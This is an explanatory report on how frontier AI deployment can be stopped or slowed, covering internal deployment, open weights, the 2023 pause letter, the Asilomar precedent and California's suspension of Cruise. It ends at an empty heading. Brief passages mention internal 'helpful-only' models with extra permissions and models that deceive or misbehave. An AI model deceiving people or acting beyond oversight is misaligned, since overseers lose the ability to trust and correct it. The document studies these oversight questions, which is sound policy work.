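# Who can stop or slow the deployment of commercially valuable AI, and how

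## What it means to stop or slow an AI system

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text, images and other data, and that people can use for many tasks, from writing software to planning a trip. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and the companies that train them are called labs. Labs sell access to their models, and other firms build those models into their own products. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with more than a hundred expert contributors. Anyone who wants to stop or slow such a system is therefore asking somebody to leave a large investment idle, at least for a while.

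Deploying a system means making it available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers, or to the staff of the lab that built it. Some laws define deployment more narrowly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier models, define deploying as making a model available to a third party and cover a lab's own use in separate provisions, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "putting into service", which includes supply "for own use" under the Act's list of definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*). Whether an order against deployment covers a system that runs only inside the company that made it therefore depends on the wording.

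### The life of a commercial model

Training is the first stage at which an AI system can be stopped, and the person who can stop it then usually works for the lab. In pre-training, the lab runs enormous quantities of data through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. In post-training, its engineers repeatedly adjust and test the model until it meets their specification. A government that restricts chip sales has some control over who can train models, but much less over what a lab does with chips it already owns. In the United States, a full licensing system for building and distributing frontier models would probably need substantial new legislation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity expressly does not authorize any mandatory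 license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal commentary site.

Internal use can begin during training. Staff may use a new model to write code, run experiments or help design its successor, and Kwon and Casper observe that a model can move gradually from experiment into daily work, with no clear moment of deployment. Some internal versions have fewer safeguards than the product. Labs keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may give them permissions that no customer gets, such as changing code or launching training runs.

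Outsiders have little say over how companies use AI systems internally. Kwon and Casper found that, as of January 2026, the California and New York laws required large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Neither law defined how much use counts as "extensive" or gave regulators an independent way to check the summaries. In Europe, a company must provide the detailed reports on a model only when it places the model on the market. These reporting requirements do not by themselves stop or slow a system. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, likewise describe outside oversight of internal use as limited.

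Before release, a lab tests the model for dangerous capabilities, usually under a safety framework, a published policy that states which capabilities call for which safeguards and when the lab would hold a model back. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its own framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as voluntary. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because a model adds little to existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing directors, must approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

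Governments can take part in the testing too. The June 2026 order set up a framework under which American developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency decide which models qualify, Roll Call (2026) reported. Participation is voluntary, though Mondaq's summary suggests that a developer who refuses could face national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The European Commission has firmer legal authority. Under *Article 92*, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code.

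Many labs first release a model to a small group. The lab picks the group, or may pick it with the government under the June order. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains the technical reason for starting small. If a fault turns up while the model has few customers, and all of them reach it through the lab's own servers, the lab can update or shut down every copy with little disruption.

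General release makes the model available to anyone who will pay, and sometimes to anyone at all. More people can then object, and some of them have legal authority to act. A legislature can ban a type of product, an agency can act against a breach of its rules, and a court can grant an injunction. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. According to BISI's commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Commission's enforcement powers start on August 2, 2026.

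Last, other companies build the model into their own goods and services, where existing regulators can act. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that most areas where AI could be used already fall under one or more agencies, which in many cases need no new powers. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, uses commercial aviation as an example, from onboard systems to air traffic control. An aviation regulator could keep an AI system out of the cockpit without waiting for new legislation, though the underlying model could still be sold for other uses.

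### What counts as stopping

People use "stop" for several quite different outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | What usually carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The law forbids a kind of system or a kind of use | Anything outside the legal definition |
| Withdrawal | A system already in use goes out of use | The developer's possession of the model, and so its ability to restore it |
| Withheld release | A lab keeps a finished model from customers | The lab's own use of the model |
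| Pause in training | A lab halts work on a new model, intending to resume | Sales of every existing product |
| Staged release | Customers get access in steps, starting with a small group | The plan for a wide release |
| Condition on release | The system may go out only with a certain safeguard, test or limit | Release, once the developer meets the condition |

The AI Act's terms can mislead because they differ from ordinary usage. A "withdrawal" keeps a system that is already in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a "recall" takes a system back from its users or disables it, which people would ordinarily call a withdrawal. The ways of stopping or slowing a system also overlap. A staged release that never gets beyond its first group is hard to tell from a withheld one, and a condition that no developer can meet amounts to a ban.

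The most important distinction is between a pause in training and a delay in release. A pause in training holds up a model that does not exist yet. Customers notice nothing at first, because current products stay on sale and the lab can still release models it has finished training. The market is affected months later, when a successor fails to appear. A delay in release affects customers at once, because it withholds a model the lab has already paid to train. The lab's researchers may not be affected at all, since they can go on using the model, including to build the next one, so a delay can leave the growth of capabilities unchanged. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of external use, because a lab's choices about what it runs in-house shape which products exist later, and how soon.

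The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework treats deployment and development separately. A model that reaches the threshold the company calls High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the higher threshold, Critical, also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until OpenAI has worked out what those safeguards should be, the framework calls for halting further development. The reasoning is that some dangers arise before release, so holding back a release does not reduce them. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

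Many public appeals ask for a pause in training, which would affect deployment only later and indirectly. Outsiders would also struggle to verify such a pause, because releases are public but work inside a lab leaves few signs that a regulator or journalist could detect. The appeal has to specify which training it means. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they are used, rather than from size alone. A pause that covered only larger pre-training runs would leave labs free to keep improving their existing models.

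### Hosted models and open weights

Whether anyone can reverse a release depends mostly on who has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. The step to downloadable matters most for stopping a system, because people outside the developer can then keep their own copies of the weights.

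When a model's weights stay on computers under the lab's control and customers send requests over the internet, the lab can intervene at any time. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the possible measures into five groups: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities or features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. A lab can combine them. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company cuts the number of requests allowed per hour for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy firms.

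Switching off a model still causes problems for firms that have built on it and come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues advise labs to write the possibility of an interruption into their contracts and to arrange fallback systems beforehand. But the lab is physically able to switch the model off, so a government that can compel the lab can also stop the model.

Developers lose this ability over every downloaded copy of a model with open weights, meaning model files that anyone may download. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), they can no longer monitor the copy, impose rate limits, revoke access, update safeguards or discontinue the model. Other people can retrain the copy, remove its safety features and pass it on without the developer's help or knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that one such modification can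 be enough to give many people a model with weakened safeguards.

The largest open models still take money and expertise to run, so the same framework expects misuse of them to concentrate among well-resourced actors. A government could also forbid companies on its territory to host a given model. But no one can get all the copies back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight release irreversible for this reason, and concludes that the steps a developer takes beforehand matter all the more. One such step is to offer the model through a hosted service for a time and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Anyone who argues against a release also has to weigh the benefits of open weights, which include private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few suppliers.

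### Three kinds of leverage

Leverage is the ability to change whether or when a system goes into use. It comes from legal authority, control of the decision, or persuasion.

Legislatures, agencies and courts have legal authority, which they can use without the company's agreement. This authority is often weaker than it looks because it has to cover the system in question. An agency may have power over cars or aircraft but none over a chatbot. Even the AI Act's provision on withdrawing a model starts with a request, which may follow a "structured dialogue" between the AI Office and the provider. A judge can order a company to stop, but a company can also ask a judge to strike down a restriction. In the United States, the grounds for doing so include freedom of speech and the limits of an agency's powers.

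Chief executives and boards decide whether to release a model, and they can hold one back without any finding that it breaks a law. Company documents determine which of them has the final say. Some of OpenAI's rules are public because the company made commitments to California's attorney general during its restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent may halt the release of a model even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the for-profit company, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Such powers have an effect only if someone is willing to use them, and a company that holds back alone risks falling behind rivals that do not.

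Researchers, employees and the public can stop or slow a system only by persuasion. They can publish evidence, sign letters, resign or stop buying the product, but the system stops only if somebody with authority or control acts in response. Persuasion works best when the problem is visible. Kwon and Casper note that companies often make improvements once people can see a problem with a released product, but face no such pressure over systems used only internally. Employees can still see problems with internal systems, and California's SB 53 protects those who report dangers, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

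### Five questions for every case

Attempts to stop an AI system differ so much that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

1. Who decided? The answer is the person or body whose act held the system back, who may not be the one who campaigned for it.
2. By what power? A statute, a permit, a board vote and a well-timed argument can all produce the same delay, but they are not equally available the next time.
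3. For how long? The clock runs from the day the restraint took effect until the system, or one at least as capable from the same developer, became available. Some restraints never took effect, and their length is zero.
4. At whose cost? The developer loses sales. Customers may lose a service they had built on, and a decision-maker may lose a job.
5. What ended it? A restraint that lasts until a safeguard is ready has done what its authors wanted. One that ends because a rival released something similar, or because the decision-maker backed down, has not.

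## The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, asked every AI lab to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, had no authority over any lab and had to rely on persuasion.

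The Future of Life Institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Policymakers would meanwhile set up regulators, liability rules and a way of tracking large stocks of computing power. Products already on the market could stay there, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

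The letter is dated March 22, 2023, but reached the press a week later with more than 1,100 names, according to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the model developer Stability AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, now lists 31,810 signatures on its website. Higher figures circulated in 2023, and the institute admitted that people had added false names before it had a proper check. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who could have called off a training run, did not sign.

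### What the labs did next

No leading lab announced a pause, and the plainest evidence that work continued came from Google. At its annual conference in May, seven weeks after the letter's date, Google (2023) announced more than 25 products and features running on a new model, PaLM 2, and said that a successor, Gemini, was "still in training". Google unveiled Gemini on December 6, and Bathgate (2023) reported in *Google Gemini shows tech giant is still in the generative AI race* that it outperformed GPT-4. For at least part of the six months, Google was therefore training the kind of system the institute had asked labs not to train.

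Some signatories kept building too. On April 19, Mostaque's company released StableLM, a language model that anyone could download, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases open-source language model* (2023). Musk announced a new lab, xAI, in July. Over the next four months, its engineers trained a prototype and then a larger model, Grok-1, as they described in xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023). When a user on X raised the apparent contradiction, Musk replied that he had signed the letter "knowing it was futile" and wanted to be on record, according to Pringle's *Meet Grok* (2023).

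Neither man's company broke the letter's terms, though. The first StableLM models had 3 and 7 billion parameters (weights), which Stability AI contrasted with GPT-3's 175 billion. GPT-3 was older and weaker than GPT-4. Grok-1 was bigger than the StableLM models but still fell short of GPT-4. Most of the labs' other models that year also fell short, at least on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The scores below are those xAI published with Grok.

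| Model | Developer | Announced in 2023 | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March, before the letter | 86.4% |
| PaLM 2 | Google | May | 78.0% |
| Inflection-1 | Inflection AI | June | 72.7% |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July | 75.0% |
| Llama 2 (largest version) | Meta | July | 68.9% |
| Grok-1 | xAI | November | 73.0% |

The table shows that the letter would have let every company except OpenAI train and sell better models than it had before, as long as they were no more powerful than GPT-4. One test does not settle which model is more powerful, however, and Claude 2 narrowly beat GPT-4 at writing code.

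OpenAI may even have complied for a while by accident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. He was correcting an early draft of the letter, which had claimed the opposite, and did not present this as a concession. Business Insider reported that Altman also pointed out that OpenAI had studied GPT-4 for more than six months between finishing its training and releasing it. That delayed the release but did not require OpenAI to halt training, which is what the institute was asking for.

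No lab stopped a training run because of the letter, and no government imposed the moratorium it called for.

### Why people signed

Almost none of the early signatories who responded to Struckman and Kupiec (2023) for *Why They're Worried* had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 signatories, received answers from 37 and spoke with 21. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody on the list expected a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. A large majority of respondents did not foresee the catastrophes that parts of the letter warn about, and many worried more about misinformation, fraud and lost jobs.

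People who signed the letter wanted to reach different audiences. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being careful. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was aiming at governments because he thought regulators, rather than a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Others mainly wanted the public to pay attention.

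The sample is small and lopsided. Only about a quarter of those contacted replied, and Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, deliberately wrote to nearly all the early signatories from there. Still, the organizers gave much the same account. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main aim was to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, at a time when people feared being called scaremongers.

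Because the coalition was so broad, its members wanted different things. James Koppel, a software researcher and signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4 at all. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. A lab that wanted to negotiate would have had trouble finding out what the signatories would accept.

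### What the letter changed

The Future of Life Institute claims a good deal of influence. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists a tougher draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public alarm. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), written six months later by the institute's executive director, adds President Biden's executive order on AI, the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act, and the first global AI safety summit, held in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration promising to cooperate.

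All of this happened after the letter, but it is hard to establish how much the letter caused. ChatGPT had reached the public in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and these products could have frightened lawmakers directly, as they had the signatories. Lawmakers who had tried either one had reason enough to hold a hearing. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before either product was released.

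The firmest evidence of the letter's influence comes from officials who cited it. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published their own open letter. They mentioned the pause letter, distanced themselves from its more alarmist passages, and called for an international summit on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, UNESCO used the pause letter to press its member states to move faster on AI ethics. In both cases officials used the letter to argue for something they already favored, so its effect was real but modest.

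The polling evidence is weaker. Tegmark told Albergotti that opinion polls had changed since the letter, and mentioned one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. To show a change, pollsters would have to ask the same question before and after the letter, and even then GPT-4 could explain the difference. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the organizers had lost their battle but that the ensuing debate had deepened public unease. That seems fair, though it is a journalist's interpretation and not a measurement. Six months after the letter, Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed it, complained in the institute's own collection of statements that no new laws had passed and that no major company had committed to openness about its training data.

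The lab leaders' behavior two months after the letter suggests that they were willing to say publicly that their technology might be catastrophic but could not be persuaded to pause their work. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman signed it, as did many other leading figures who had not signed the pause letter. Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not ask them to do anything.

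By September, Aguirre hoped governments would slow AI down. He told Axios that the British summit was the best chance of doing so, and cited China's approval process for chatbots as proof that a state can delay releases if it wants to.

### The objections, then and later

Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The institute answered that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. That is workable, but the letter did not specify a threshold. According to The Decoder, Altman also said that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues, and that the letter omitted these. He had a point, since a limit on new and bigger models does not restrict new uses of an existing one.

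Other critics objected to the letter's emphasis. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, was among those who accused the institute of promoting science-fiction scenarios at the expense of harms already happening. Her criticism was awkward because the first reference in the letter's notes is a paper she co-wrote. The institute replied that the concerns were compatible and that it supported work on both. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews slightly support its position, since many signatories were themselves worried about present harms.

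Some worried that rivals, above all in China, would catch up during a pause. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for that, but conceded that the reforms on its list would take longer. A pause short enough to preserve the leaders' advantage would therefore end before the reforms were finished, and the institute could promise only that it would help build political will. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of human extinction from AI, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little.

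Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, told Axios that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had damaged their standing with AI developers, whose help they would need. Hoffman was not a neutral judge, because he had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was training its own models.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities but held that the idea had "made little sense" in 2023. Amodei questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control later systems, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger, because the models of 2026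 misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

Amodei's company was among the labs the letter addressed, and he has an interest in believing that the right moment came later. His argument is still strong on safety research, but it is weaker against the rest of the letter. Setting up a regulator, writing liability rules or training independent auditors takes years and does not require a model that can deceive people. Starting early on these would have had some value, although it did not require a six-month halt in training.

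### The scientists who did pause

When asked for a precedent, the institute pointed to biology. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science* about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

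Scientists complied with the moratorium, and Berg later said that compliance was universal. It lasted about seven months, slightly longer than the pause the institute wanted in 2023. It ended in February 1975 with a meeting of about 150 people, most of them scientists, at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. Berg and his colleagues had called for such a meeting in their letter, so there was a plan for ending the pause, and it ended because safeguards were ready to replace it.

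The 2023 letter differs most obviously from the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA in who signed it. Most of the 2023 signers were asking others to stop, while the eleven scientists who signed in 1974 were offering to hold up their own work and risk losing priority to less scrupulous competitors. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed a central method for recombining DNA, and Paul Berg, who had already shelved a tumor-virus experiment.

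Funders also backed Berg's group. The US National Institutes of Health set up an advisory committee within months, and Britain's Medical Research Council told its own scientists to hold off. Nearly all the research depended on public money, so a biologist who carried on could lose the next grant. A lab that ignored the 2023 letter faced no comparable risk, and its investors would more likely have objected to a pause.

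The moratorium also faced less commercial pressure than the 2023 letter did. Cohen and Boyer's method was already known to have commercial promise, and Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. But Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, until 1976, so no firm had customers to lose during the moratorium. By 2023 Microsoft and Google were openly racing to put language models into their products, and the financial stakes have become much larger since. In July 2026 roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

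Berg's request was also easier to follow, because a biologist could tell from the plan of an experiment whether the request covered it. But before training a model, an AI lab can only estimate how powerful it will be.

### Two later appeals from outside the labs

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with a shorter statement that went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. The institute lists 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as in 2023. Such a ban would require legislation or a treaty, which the institute could not enact itself.

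Development did not slow. Eleven months later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Meanwhile, the US government had moved away from compulsion, and its June 2026 executive order expressly did not authorize mandatory licenses for new models.

The second appeal came from mathematicians, whose field AI was transforming. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026 (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that this harms mathematics because a solution is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding. Like the superintelligence statement,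 and unlike a July 2026 letter from lab employees, the appeal came from people who had no part in building the models.

Twenty-five days later, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Much of the work may have been under way before the medallists published, so the timing does not prove that OpenAI considered and dismissed their objection. But the company could still have held the manuscripts back. Medallists have great influence over what journals accept and whom the profession honors, but OpenAI did not need a journal's approval to post preprints. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

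## California's suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis

Cruise, a driverless taxi company in San Francisco, had less freedom than OpenAI because it needed permits from two state agencies to sell rides. On October 24, 2023, one of the agencies suspended Cruise's permits, and the company had to take its driverless cars off California's roads at once. General Motors (GM) had bought control of Cruise in 2016 for $581 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*, and had been covering its losses since.

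### Who issued the permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. No company may deploy an autonomous vehicle there until the department approves its application, a rule the department kept when it revised its regulations (California DMV, 2025). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees companies that carry passengers for hire, decides whether the company may offer rides to the public and charge for them.

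| Permit | Agency | What it allowed | Status after October 24, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Tests with a person ready to take over | Still valid |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Tests with nobody at the wheel | Suspended |
| Deployment | DMV | Driverless operation beyond testing | Suspended |
| Passenger service | CPUC | Carrying the public and charging fares | No use for driverless rides without the DMV's permit |

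Either agency could therefore stop the service, but San Francisco, where the cars operated, could not. The city had asked the CPUC to set safety requirements before letting driverless services expand, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). In August 2023 the CPUC nevertheless allowed Cruise and Waymo, a sister company of Google, to charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV, which could suspend Cruise's permits, asked the company to halve its fleet during its investigation, and Cruise agreed.

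### The collision and the order

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a crosswalk in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She was seriously hurt.

Cruise met officials from the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV found out from another government agency, asked for the rest of the recording and received it on October 13. It suspended Cruise's permits eleven days later.

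Cruise insisted at the time that it had shared the footage. It and GM then hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, which concluded that Cruise's staff had not set out to deceive regulators but had left out vital information because of technical difficulties, bad decisions and misplaced priorities, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Employees had tried to play the full video, relying on it to show the dragging instead of describing it themselves, but the main technical difficulty was a poor internet connection. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, so its conclusion about intent calls for some caution.

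The suspension did not depend on that verdict. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds. Two were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and these applied to the deployment permit. The other two applied to driverless testing. One covers any "act or omission" that makes testing an unreasonable risk to the public, so an honest failure to mention the dragging could be enough. Under the other, the department must act immediately if public safety requires it.

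The DMV also refused to let Cruise's test cars run until it could decide whether they were safe, even though the crash had happened under the deployment permit. It reasoned that the car's attempt to pull over suggested a general weakness in how Cruise's vehicles responded when a pedestrian was involved.

### From suspension to closure

Cruise did not appeal. On October 26 it halted its driverless cars nationwide, although California's order did not apply in Texas or Arizona. In early November it recalled 950 vehicles to change the software that controls what a car does after a crash. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive and co-founder, resigned on November 19. In December the company dismissed nine executives, including its chief operating officer, and cut about 900 jobs, nearly a quarter of its workforce.

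The penalties were small and came slowly. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million fine at the CPUC and offered to pay $75,000. A judge there ordered Cruise to attach the law firm's findings to its settlement motion, and Cruise said in a filing that the report was public. The case ended in June 2024 with Cruise paying $112,500. In September, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, obtained a $1.5 million penalty from Cruise over incomplete crash reports. In November, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

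On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and move the engineers to driver-assistance features for private cars. More than $10 billion had gone into Cruise since 2016, according to *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (Rivard, 2024). GM owned about 90% of Cruise and expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year (GM, 2024). The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, less than GM expected to save in a day. Cruise could easily have paid fines of that size, but it could not keep operating without its permits.

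### Why the order worked at once

Driverless operation without a permit was illegal, so the DMV could stop Cruise's driverless taxis by suspending its permits, without having to show that Cruise had broken some other law. US law requires no such permit for frontier models.

The DMV could also act before anyone reviewed its evidence. The California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* ordinarily requires the DMV to give 30 days' written notice before suspending a deployment permit. But the rules allow an immediate suspension when there is an unreasonable risk to public safety, and the DMV used that power. Cruise had 60 days to demand a hearing on its testing permit before the DMV's own director or a representative. Requesting a hearing would not have lifted the suspension in the meantime.

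The suspension put the burden of delay on Cruise, when it usually falls on the regulator. If an agency has to win in court before it can stop a company, the company keeps earning money during the case and has a reason to prolong it. Cruise was losing money each day under a suspension with no end date, and it had to persuade the DMV that it had fixed the problem. If the order had been a mistake, it would still have been expensive for Cruise before the company had a chance to get it corrected.

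The suspension was easy to enforce because the cars were in California. They were visible on public streets, and according to the order, police could impound any that Cruise operated under a suspended permit. Unlike a software company, which can serve customers from a distant data center, Cruise could not serve San Francisco from another state.

The DMV's power had limits. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could legally have kept developing the technology on the same streets. The order also applied only in California. Cruise's wider shutdown was voluntary, but a company that runs similar software everywhere would have had trouble explaining why a car judged unsafe in San Francisco was safe in Phoenix.

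### Waymo kept driving

The order named only Cruise, so Waymo, which needed the same kinds of permit, kept carrying passengers in San Francisco. It has since grown much larger. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month in the state. In August the CPUC had approved an expansion that covers 18 counties. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, with 15 more planned. It had raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October.

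The suspension gave people in San Francisco who objected to Cruise's safety record what they wanted, but not those who objected to driverless taxis in general, because passengers could switch to the competitor. The DMV's regulations exist, according to its 2023 statement, to "facilitate the safe testing and deployment" of autonomous vehicles, and the agency was never trying to stop the technology.

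The department has since given itself less drastic options than suspension. On April 28, 2026, it made the most significant changes to its rules since it first permitted driverless cars in 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It can now limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or keep its cars off the road in certain weather (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). This means it can order a fleet cut like the one it asked Cruise to make in 2023, when it wanted the company to halve its fleet. The same changes opened California's roads to heavy self-driving trucks.

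The DMV soon applied the new rules to Waymo. On November 5, 2026, three of the company's cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways from November 11, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. This time the department modified the permit instead of suspending it. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in every market where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but kept serving ordinary streets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The ban has no set end date, and the company has to show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

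Waymo's earlier halt to freeway rides gives some idea of how much business such a restriction takes away. Waymo stopped the rides in May 2026 after similar incidents and gradually restored them from the end of July. Hubbard calculated that its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, then rose to about 357,000 in September. Summer demand or other changes could explain part of that drop. Even if the freeway halt caused all of it, Waymo lost a modest share of its rides for a few months, while Cruise lost its entire driverless service. A regulator that can impose the smaller loss will probably act sooner and more often. But the problem in the construction zones came back within months of the first halt, so milder measures may also need repeating.

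### What closed Cruise

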